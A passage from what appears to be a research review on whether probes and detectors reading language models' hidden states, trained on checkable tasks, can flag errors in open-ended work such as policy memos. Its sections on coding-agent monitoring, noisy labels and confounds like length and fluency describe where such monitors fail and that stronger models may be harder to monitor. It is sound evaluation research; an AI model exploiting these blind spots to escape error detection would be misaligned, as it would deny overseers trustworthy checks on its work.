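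*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) is a counterexample to the strict standard. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring proper nesting, so "))((" follows the first rule but not the second. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Yet when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with the most common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more often, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule they predicted. The signature was still a good predictor of which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, but a detector has to predict which of a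 single model's answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues also found that disabling attention patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tests a signature only on puzzles could therefore wrongly conclude that it plays no part in other tasks.

Even a feature that the model uses may be tied to one format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied how four models represent relations such as "opposite of". They added up the outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. For the same relation, the vector from multiple-choice prompts was nearly perpendicular to the vector from prompts that asked for a free answer. Other heads represented the relation more consistently across formats. Steering with their outputs had smaller effects but worked more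 reliably when the format or language changed. For transfer, a signature that stays the same across formats may therefore be a better choice than the one with the strongest causal effect.

A probe can rely on both features the model uses and features it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) compared the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily with those that most affected the output of Gemma-2-9B, and found that only about 12% overlapped (*Decodability is Not Causality*). Removing the overlapping features changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. A probe limited to the shared features might transfer better, which would be fairly easy to test.

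The written reasoning may have little effect on the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct trace and had Gemma-2-9B continue from there. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Human annotators found fewer such cases on BIG-Bench Hard than the automatic labels did, but the rate was still higher than on GSM8K. A step detector could therefore correctly flag an error that doesn't change the answer, particularly on easy questions.

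Researchers could test whether the model uses the signature on the traffic memo without knowing the best policy. They would change the signature in the hidden states partway through the model's reasoning and see whether the recommendation changed more than it did after random changes of the same size. If the recommendation did change more, the signature would be part of how the model reaches it. People would still have to judge the memos to find out whether the signature marks bad ones.

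## Evidence from long text, code, professional questions and agents

Few researchers have tested probes on tasks with no answer key, because people have to judge every output first. The closest studies use long factual answers, code, professional questions and agents that repair software. Hidden states usually contain a useful signal in these settings. It is less clear how much they add to simpler methods based on the text, its length or the difficulty of the task.

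### From short answers to long ones

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained linear probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call hallucinated entities. They asked models for detailed answers on subjects such as virology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them by searching the web for evidence that they were real. The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Labelling single entities avoids judging a whole document right or wrong, but the labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%.

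The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. These include perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words, and semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes on a mixture of long answers and TriviaQA answers.

| Test set | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Best baseline | Probe, Llama-3.3-70B | Best baseline |
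|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in training) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (not in training) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

They also trained probes for the smaller model on only one kind of answer. On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on TriviaQA. On long answers, probes trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, however many trivia questions were used in training. If the probes trained on long answers scored about 0.85 there, like the one in the table, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.75, no better than perplexity, which needs no training.

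This matters for puzzles because they, like trivia, are easy to label. A long answer contains plenty of names and dates like those in a trivia answer, but also details that depend on earlier sentences and long stretches with nothing to check. A probe trained on trivia has no examples of the last two. If puzzles are narrow in the same way, generating more of them won't supply the missing examples, and some labelled long text will be necessary.

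The evidence for this comes from one model and one pair of datasets, and part of the 0.10 may come from the labels. The probes trained on long answers were trained and tested on Claude's labels, so they may have picked up Claude's labeling tendencies, such as marking an entity as hallucinated when the search found too little information. Going from trivia to long answers is also a smaller change than going from puzzles to memos, because trivia and long answers both depend on recalling facts.

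The MATH result shows transfer in the opposite direction, from factual text to a task with an answer key. Since a mathematical solution has no entities, Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Their probe's AUROC of about 0.85 is far above the 0.50 to 0.60 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe reached on GSM8K, but the trivia probe used only the question. For the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than Obeso and colleagues' probe.

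Taking the highest score also favours long solutions. Suppose every token has a 0.1% chance of scoring above some threshold, whether or not the solution is right. A 200-token solution then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and an 800-token solution has a 55% chance. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the probe could partly be detecting length, which none of the baselines uses.

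The probes miss many hallucinated entities even in the kind of text they were trained for. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities in LongFact answers, they detect 59% of the hallucinated ones for the smaller model and 65% for the larger. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. The probes also aren't designed to detect faulty reasoning or false claims about real things. In a memo on charging drivers, they might flag an invented traffic study, but probably not a conclusion that the real studies don't support.

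### Probes that read another model's text

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when it judged another model's answers. (These probes also made small changes to the weights of the model reading the text.) The signal therefore seems to depend mostly on how a model reads the text rather than on how the author model produced it.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave finished answers to a separate model, the observer, and trained a linear probe on the observer's hidden states, averaged over each answer. The probe predicts whether an answer contains anything its source documents don't support. Human annotators had marked the unsupported passages in 15,090 training answers from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions.

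On 2,700 new answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer. The best external baseline, a text classifier trained on the same annotations, scored 0.864. A probe trained on people's judgements can therefore work well, though its lead over a text classifier is small. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores gave an AUROC of 0.924, which suggests that the two methods catch partly different errors.

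The probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval, whose labels come with the dataset. They scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue, and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries. Length may explain some of this, because HaluEval's false answers to questions tend to be longer than its true ones. In RAGTruth, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.71 on questions and 0.52 on summaries, so a probe that partly relied on length would do well on HaluEval's questions but gain nothing on its summaries. Within RAGTruth, however, length accounts for little of the best probe's success, because comparing only answers of similar length lowered its AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

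Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on short answers to questions, which a program had labelled by their overlap with a reference answer. They had 428,619 such examples for most observers, about 28 times the number of human-labelled examples. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, while the most comparable probes trained on human labels scored 0.79 to 0.85. Length alone scored 0.66, so training on the program's labels gave little or no improvement over using length. The training sets differed in more than label quality, because the short answers came without source documents and the program marked answers as wrong rather than unsupported. Moving from puzzles to memos would involve the same kinds of change.

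### From code to prose

Like puzzle answers, code can be checked by a program, which runs tests on it. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) used such tests to help label the tokens where mistakes occurred. GPT-4o wrote solutions to programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass, and the tokens they changed counted as errors. Gros and Devanbu then trained a probe on the hidden states of a much smaller model as it read the code.

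Gros and Devanbu then ran the code-trained probe on 1,200 items from HaluBench, a collection of true and hallucinated answers in ordinary language. It predicted which answers were hallucinated with an AUROC of 0.72, which is impressive for a probe trained only on code. This is the closest result to a successful transfer from work that can be checked exactly to prose.

Its probabilities were much less useful than its ranking. The probe was overconfident, and rescaling its output required labelled examples from HaluBench. Gros and Devanbu measured the result with a skill score, which compares the probe's Brier score, B, with that of a constant prediction of the overall rate of correct answers, p:

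skill = 1 − B / (p(1 − p))

A score of 0 means that the probe predicts no better than the constant prediction, and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. After rescaling, the probe scored 0.07. If half the answers were correct, the constant prediction would have a Brier score of 0.25, and the probe would reduce it only to about 0.23.

The paper reports no external baseline on HaluBench, so answer length or wording could account for some of the 0.72. The probe also transferred less well from later layers, although the choice of layer made little difference to its performance on code. A researcher with only code results might therefore have chosen a layer that transfers badly.

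Transfer within code was weaker than one might expect from the HaluBench result. When Gros and Devanbu left one of their four collections out of training, the AUROC for finding faulty lines in GPT-4o's code was between 0.55 and 0.67 on the missing one. With all four in training, it had been 0.76 overall, partly because some collections contain far more errors than others. (Judging lines is a different task from judging whole answers, so neither score is comparable with the 0.72.)

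The collection taken from real software projects is the most relevant to open-ended work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.66 on it and a skill score of 0.08 after rescaling. A method that doesn't use hidden states did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 and a skill score of 0.19. It has GPT-4o write five more versions of the program and rates the parts that recur as more likely to be correct.

### Professional questions and strong baselines

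A probe can do well on its own and still add little to what is already visible in the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the difference on cybersecurity questions. They built a strong baseline from the answer, its format, the full text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Then they added a hidden-state probe and recorded the gain:

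gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

The multiple-choice questions had reference answers. For the free responses, the models had to recall the catalogue codes of hacking techniques and software weaknesses from their descriptions. A program marked a response wrong if it contained a code that wasn't in the catalogue, so a real code for the wrong technique counted as correct. The task is free text only in a narrow sense, and is much more like a factual quiz than professional advice.

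| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, free response | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free response | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On free responses, a detector using only hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.944. For the same model, a classifier given only which codes the response contained scored higher, at 0.983, presumably because the same invented codes keep recurring. Li, Ma and Wang say their data can't show how well the detectors would do on codes absent from training.

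The gains are about ten times larger on multiple choice, mostly because the baseline left more room for improvement there. Adding hidden states closed about 14% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score on free responses for both models, compared with 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama on multiple choice. The small gains on free responses are therefore weak evidence that hidden states matter less when the answer is free text.

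The measured gain from adding hidden states depends heavily on the baseline. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the token probabilities and repeated answers, Qwen's gain on multiple choice rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. The gain rose because the baseline fell much further, to 0.568. Comparing a probe with only that weaker baseline would make hidden states look extremely valuable.

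*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on a wider range of tasks, using GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. The next table averages the results over four models. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states. The last column gives the best result from nine detectors that don't read hidden states.

| Task | SAPLMA | Best detector without hidden states |
|---|---|---|
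| Factual and reading questions | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Tool calls | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The last column has a slight advantage because it shows the best of nine scores, chosen after the results were known. Even allowing for that, hidden states were clearly better only on questions and tool calls, where the model has to select the right function and arguments. Scores were lowest on summaries, the most open-ended task in the table, although noisy labels may have reduced them. *OpenHalDet* trained and tested SAPLMA on the same dataset each time, so these results don't measure transfer. They suggest that 0.63 on summaries would be a good result for a puzzle-trained probe.

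### Coding agents

Agentic coding is closer to office work than question answering is, since agents read files, run programs and revise their work over dozens of steps. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents 500 real problem reports (issues) from open-source software. A repair counts as successful if it passes the test suite.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded two models' hidden states during 22,714 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They ran the tests after every edit and trained linear probes to predict the state of the program at each step. The probes predicted whether the program passed all its tests, and whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.78 when they applied probes trained on one benchmark to the other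 without refitting. Probes for whether the code could be parsed or compiled fell close to chance, probably because nearly all the code in SWE-bench Verified could be.

The only control was a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 0.50. That shows the probes weren't just fitting noise, but it doesn't rule out simpler cues. For example, the number of failing tests can't drop below its starting value until the agent edits the program, so a probe could beat chance by detecting how far along the run was.

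The probes could also predict the results of edits the agent had not yet made, which Silva and colleagues interpret as a form of planning. For one model, the AUROC for passing all the tests fell from 0.77 to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to about 0.65 on Pro. It hardly fell after that and was still about 0.60 on Pro at 50 steps. A probe that detected easy tasks would predict success equally well at any distance, so task difficulty could explain why the AUROC levelled off.

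*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated attempts at the same task to separate the task's difficulty from what happens in a particular run. In one of its examples, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task.

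In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × between-task

Here *w* is the share of pairs of failed and successful runs that come from the same task. For one of Silva and colleagues' models, *w* was only 0.00068. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would therefore raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003, so the pooled AUROC is almost no guide to how well a detector separates good runs from bad runs of the same task.

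Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained their own linear probes on Silva and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified runs. The probes read the hidden state after one, three, five or ten agent turns and predicted whether the run would succeed. The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. A baseline that used only the length of the run so far did no better within tasks, but over all runs of the second model it beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09. The hidden states encoded that length almost perfectly.

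This doesn't contradict Silva and colleagues' results, because their probes read every stage of a run and predict whether the program works at that point. Nobody has tested those probes within tasks. The early probes may also have failed because there was little to detect. In another collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the agent's visible behaviour, and the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Silva and colleagues also had to leave out runs of more than 16,000 tokens for their second model to save memory, although the median run in the full dataset has about 36,000.

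More capable models may be harder to monitor. Across 17 models in a third collection, predictions from visible behaviour were less accurate for stronger models (a correlation of −0.66). For the two strongest, the within-task AUROCs were 0.44 and 0.49.

Issue difficulty strongly predicts whether a coding agent's run will fail. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), seven models each attempted every issue in SWE-bench Verified once. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the same issue reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the run's first 20 steps. These predictors use the text of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs, not hidden states, so their weak performance is not evidence against probes. Adding their scores to issue difficulty and model identity left the AUROC essentially unchanged.

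Shi and Assunção acknowledge that the 0.92 isn't available in practice, because it requires knowing how other models did on the same issue. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave a predictor only each issue's text and the software project's name, and it scored about 0.60 on two other collections.

Whether difficulty is a nuisance depends on what the detector is for. A detector of difficulty would help a city send memos on the hardest subjects to an expert. But only within-task accuracy matters when the city is choosing among ten drafts of the memo on charging drivers, or when deciding whether to stop a run that is going wrong. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only if the within-task AUROC was at least 0.84, or 0.93 on a tighter budget.

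### The missing direct test

None of these studies, or the studies of logic, mathematics and facts, trains a detector on puzzles, freezes it and runs it on open-ended work that people have judged. Researchers have instead tested transfer between more similar tasks. The table lists the transfers described here, with the best baseline that needed no training on the target task.

| Study | Training data | Test data | Source of the test labels | Probe | Best external baseline |
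|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Trivia answers | Long factual answers | Claude with web search | about 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long answers and trivia | MATH | Answer key | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Short answers to questions | Answers based on documents | People | 0.64–0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gros and Devanbu | Code | HaluBench | The dataset | 0.72 | None |
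| Silva and colleagues | One coding benchmark | Another coding benchmark | Test suites | 0.63–0.78 | None |

The 0.73 comes from asking the largest observer directly whether the answer was supported. Where a baseline exists, a transferred probe clearly beat it only once, on MATH with the 70-billion-parameter model.

These results don't together show that a probe trained on puzzles would work on memos. Zhang and colleagues' logic-trained probes ranked mathematics answers fairly well, and Gros and Devanbu's code-trained probe worked on prose, but these were different probes on different models. Even on one model, a puzzle probe could work on code and a code probe on prose without the puzzle probe working on prose. Suppose the puzzle probe's scores correlate at 0.5 with the code probe's, and the code probe's correlate at 0.5 with the prose probe's. By Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's formula, a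 similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. But the correlation between the puzzle and prose probes could be anything from −0.5 to 1, and at −0.5 the puzzle probe's AUROC on prose would be about 0.21.

The largest untested step is transfer from checkable faults to poor judgement. Someone can check invented details, unsupported statements, non-existent codes and failed tests against a source, a catalogue or a program. None of these studies has labels for poor judgement, so they could not test transfer to it or even train a probe on it directly.

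## Scoring a detector when the right answer is unclear

To test a detector on memos, someone has to decide which memos are badly reasoned. Without an answer key, researchers can use experts' ratings, a model that applies an expert's rubric, outcomes that become known later, errors planted in sound work, or agreement between repeated answers. All five produce some wrong labels, which can make the detector's AUROC look too low or too high, depending on whether the labeling mistakes are related to its scores.

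### Experts' ratings

Experts can grade answers when there is no answer key, but they often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 would mean that grades depended only on the essays. In another study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German exam scripts on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average.

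Averaging several graders helps. If one grader's reliability is r, the standard formula for the average of k graders is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.58, averaging three graders' scores gives a reliability of 0.81, and averaging 17 gives 0.96, which the 1968 study also found. But averaging removes only the disagreements between graders. Nagl reports that grades rise with length and legal jargon, and if all the graders share that preference, averaging won't remove it.

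Experts may do better when they compare two answers than when they score one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, then asked practising attorneys to judge them both by comparing pairs and by scoring answers with a rubric. The rankings from comparisons had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rankings from rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring. A single comparison was unreliable, with a win rate of only 0.669 for the better answer, but there were about 50 comparisons per task.

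Comparisons suit AUROC, which is also based on pairs. They don't show where acceptable work begins, so they can't be used to test a threshold. The quality levels may also have been unusually easy to order because the prompts that produced them changed every aspect of quality together, as Nagl notes.

### Rubrics applied by a model

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often have experts write a rubric once and let a language model apply it to every answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 413 open-ended questions about US law. Each rubric has about nine yes-or-no criteria, and an answer is correct only if it meets all of them and its citations are genuine. To check the grading, three attorneys and three models each marked the same 341 criteria, drawn from 45 answers. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria (Cohen's kappa 0.64). The models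 agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.5% to 87.4% (kappa 0.71 to 0.73).

This doesn't mean that the models grade better than attorneys. Nagl points out that such studies compare the model with a majority but people with one another. If pairs of attorneys agree 83.4% of the time, the three attorneys must have split on about a quarter of the criteria. Each attorney then agrees with the majority about 92% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people more evenly, on 101 tasks in finance and law. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and three models agreed with individual experts at 0.54 to 0.61.

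These figures are probably better than those for policy memos would be, because Drozdov and colleagues chose questions with objective answers and left out legal work that involves strategy or judgement under uncertainty. Simple criteria also help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades research reports, agreement between models and people was about 20 percentage points lower when graders could give partial credit.

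A model grader can also agree well with human graders on average and still get individual grades very wrong. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a model graded three model-written judgments for a professional exam, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

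Several models can share the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric clauses on which five models disagreed most and had one of the five clarify them. On news summaries, a standard measure of agreement among the five rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Clarifying an ambiguous clause may commit all the models to a reading that the experts did not have in mind.

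### How random labelling errors lower the score

Suppose that a share α of the memos labelled bad are actually good, and a share β of those labelled good are actually bad. If these mistakes are independent of the detector's score, apart from any link through the memo's true quality, then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − 0.5)

This is a rearranged form of a result that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Let α and β both be 0.15 and the true AUROC 0.85. Now pick a memo labelled bad and one labelled good:

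- Both labels are right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the detector then orders the pair correctly 85% of the time.
- Both labels are wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the detector then appears correct only 15% of the time.
- Exactly one label is wrong with probability 0.255. The two memos are then equally good or equally bad, so the detector appears correct half the time.

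The total is 0.614 + 0.003 + 0.128 = 0.745, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to have an AUROC of 0.745.

GPT-5.4, the grading model that Drozdov and colleagues chose, wrongly passed 5.6% of all criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%. It failed 33.7% of criteria in total, so about 21% of its "fail" labels and about 8% of its "pass" labels were wrong. With these shares as α and β, a true AUROC of 0.85 would again appear as about 0.75, and a perfect detector would score only 0.85. This treats the attorneys' majority as the truth, though it must sometimes be wrong. Both error shares also depend on how common bad work is, so when bad work is rare, careful graders can still produce a high α.

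Noise also shrinks the differences between detectors. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.05 higher than a text baseline's, the labels in the first example reduce the difference to 0.035. A researcher who knows α and β can reverse the formula to estimate the true values, but would need more memos to detect the smaller difference.

### When graders and detectors respond to the same thing

The formula doesn't apply if the graders' mistakes are related to the detector's score. The observed AUROC can then be too high, and fluency is the most commonly suspected cause.

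Suppose 200 memos vary in whether they are sound and whether they are fluent, with 50 of each combination. Graders approve all the memos that are both sound and fluent, half of those that are only sound, half of those that are only fluent, and none of those that are neither.

| Memos | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and fluent | 50 | 0 |
| Sound but clumsy | 25 | 25 |
| Unsound but fluent | 25 | 25 |
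| Unsound and clumsy | 0 | 50 |

A detector that measures only fluency has a true AUROC of 0.5 for soundness. Against the graders' labels, its AUROC is 0.75, because 75 of the 100 approved memos are fluent, compared with 25 of the 100 rejected ones. A detector that identified soundness perfectly would also score 0.75, because 75 approved memos and 25 rejected ones are sound, so we couldn't tell from these scores which detector measures soundness.

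A second panel of graders with the same taste as the first would agree with it and make the labels look more reliable. Yang, Chen and colleagues warn that high agreement may only mean that raters have converged on surface cues. A faulty labelling rule can also make labels look more reliable. The keyword labels used by Villuri and colleagues created a probe signal that persisted in transfer tests.

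Comparing only memos that are about equally fluent can reveal the problem. Among the 100 fluent memos in the example, the fluency detector falls to 0.5, while the soundness detector rises to 0.83. This comparison requires measuring fluency separately, and it may miss other shared preferences that nobody has thought to measure, such as a liking for familiar recommendations.

### Later outcomes

A well-reasoned forecast can still turn out wrong, so checking forecasts against events doesn't fully replace graders. If a careful analyst gives an event a 70% chance, and that is the best possible estimate, there is still a 30% chance that it won't happen.

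Labeling reasoning by its outcome can make a detector look much worse than it is. Suppose half the forecasts in a test are well reasoned and turn out right 80% of the time, while the other half are badly reasoned and turn out right 55% of the time. If the outcome is used as the label, α is 0.31, because 20 of every 65 wrong forecasts were well reasoned, and β is 0.41, because 55 of every 135 right ones were badly reasoned. The noise formula then gives a measured AUROC of 0.60 for a detector of bad reasoning whose true AUROC is 0.85.

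Averaging over many forecasts by the same model would reduce the effect of luck, but it would label the model, not any one piece of reasoning. The problem is worse for advice. Yang, Chen and colleagues reject case outcomes as a measure of legal briefs because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors its side. Similarly, if a city adopts the traffic charge and congestion falls, that doesn't show that the memo argued well for the charge.

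### Planted errors

A researcher can also add a known error to work that seems sound. The label for that error is then nearly certain, although the original may contain mistakes nobody noticed. The weakness of this method is that the detector's score depends on which errors the researcher adds.

Villuri and colleagues planted errors in the conclusions of logical arguments. With the smallest model, their probe separated valid conclusions from negated ones with an AUROC of about 0.99, but the AUROC was only 0.76 to 0.81 when the error replaced one thing named in the premises with another. The AUROC over all errors was 0.968 because more than three-quarters were negations. Giving each type of error equal weight lowers it to 0.900. Neither number can be used to predict performance on naturally occurring errors, because nobody chose the mix of error types to match them.

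Planted errors could include some failures of judgement. An editor could remove the discussion of the main objection from a good memo on the traffic charge, or replace a representative set of cities with two favourable ones. The edit would have to leave no other trace, such as a shorter text or an abrupt transition, because the detector might respond to that instead. The probe would also be reading hidden states for text the model did not generate, and earlier results suggest that errors supplied to a model can be much easier to detect than errors it makes itself.

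### Repeated answers

When people have no answer key, they can ask a model the same question many times and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This misses errors that the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer as the original. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes similar "stubborn" errors, which look like knowledge because the model makes them with high confidence. If answers were labeled correct whenever the samples agreed, a detector that correctly flagged such an error would appear to have raised a false alarm. The method can also mistake good reasoning for error, since a model might recommend the traffic charge in half its memos, oppose it in the other half, and argue well in all of them.

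Repeated sampling is more informative when every sample can be checked against an answer key. Subhnil and colleagues used it to show that, even in mathematics, reasoning traces with the same label, "wrong", can differ in important ways. They collected 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard problems. About 17% of the larger model's traces ended in a wrong answer. For each wrong trace, they returned to successive points in the reasoning, had the model continue from each point 8 or 16 times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

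For every point, they then took the highest success rate found there or at any later point. A trace counts as recoverable as long as this figure is above 10%. Suppose that five successive points give 4, 0, 5, 0 and 0 successes out of 8. The trace is still recoverable at the second point, because the third has a success rate of 63%. It stops being recoverable at the fourth. This gives three types of failure:

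- In a capability gap, the trace is unrecoverable from the start, so the problem is probably beyond the model.
- In a near miss, the trace stays recoverable to the end, so another attempt could well succeed.
- In a trace lost at one step, the model could have solved the problem until that step but almost never could afterwards, for example because of a sign error that it then built on.

Subhnil and colleagues then checked which types of wrong trace their confidence probe missed. This probe predicted correct answers only slightly better than text features did. They counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

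| Type of failure | Share of the 8B model's wrong traces | Missed by the 4B model's probe | Missed by the 8B model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The miss rates are high partly because most traces are right, so a well-calibrated probe seldom gives a trace less than a 50% chance of being right. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The cutoff alone doesn't explain the gap between the types, though. After adjusting for difficulty, trace length, the position of the answer and the model's chance of success at the start, the larger model's probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a trace lost at one step than a near miss. For the smaller model, the adjusted difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum set in advance for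 a difference to count.

The probe is therefore best at finding the rarest failures, which are also the ones that another attempt might fix, possibly because a model that has made a decisive mistake and built on it is no longer uncertain. When the probe is transferred to a new task, the mix of failures may be different, so the AUROC could change even if the probe detected each type as well as before.

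A second probe, which read the same hidden states, reversed the order. For the larger model, the confidence probe gave a random lost trace a better score than a random near miss 76% of the time, while the second probe did so only 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues had trained the second probe partly on the success rates of the continuations, which by definition stay higher in near misses. The probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, two detectors with similar overall scores can differ in which failures they rank as worst.

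Locating the decisive step was harder still. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find it came within two steps 46.3% of the time. The rule that uses only the length of the trace did so 46.9% of the time, and it matched or beat all ten versions of the probe. But averaging five versions gave a lead of 2.6 points over the length rule in one of two training set-ups. For the larger model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

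Noisy labels may be part of the reason. If continuations from some point succeed 20% of the time, eight independent ones will all fail about 17% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues labelled some traces twice, using different numbers of continuations. Of 815 traces labelled as lost at one step in one round, 84 were in a different category in the other round. A continuation also counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if its argument is invalid.

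Labeling memos this way would take a lot of human work. Generating eight continuations from each of ten points in one memo's reasoning would produce 80 more memos, and people would have to judge them all.

### A defensible conclusion with a bad argument

Suppose the memo recommends charging drivers because traffic fell by 20% in another city that introduced a charge, but doesn't mention that the city also opened a metro line that year. Many transport experts might support the recommendation for other reasons, so the conclusion is defensible, but the argument is bad. Graders would therefore label the memo sound if they judged its recommendation and faulty if they judged its argument.

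The same thing can happen in a puzzle, where a lucky guess counts as correct, but it is likely to matter more in professional work. Akyürek and colleagues found that models often reach correct legal or financial conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A city that only wants to know whether to introduce the charge might not mind, but it should if it plans to rely on the model again, because the same way of reasoning could lead to a bad recommendation next time.

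Nagl sets out German examination law's rules for this problem. Examiners may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, but they may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. They also may not penalise an error twice. If the memo overestimates the fall in traffic and then correctly calculates the charge's revenue from that estimate, the revenue figure is wrong, but the calculation isn't a second mistake. A step-level label should therefore reflect whether the calculation is correct given the estimate it started from.

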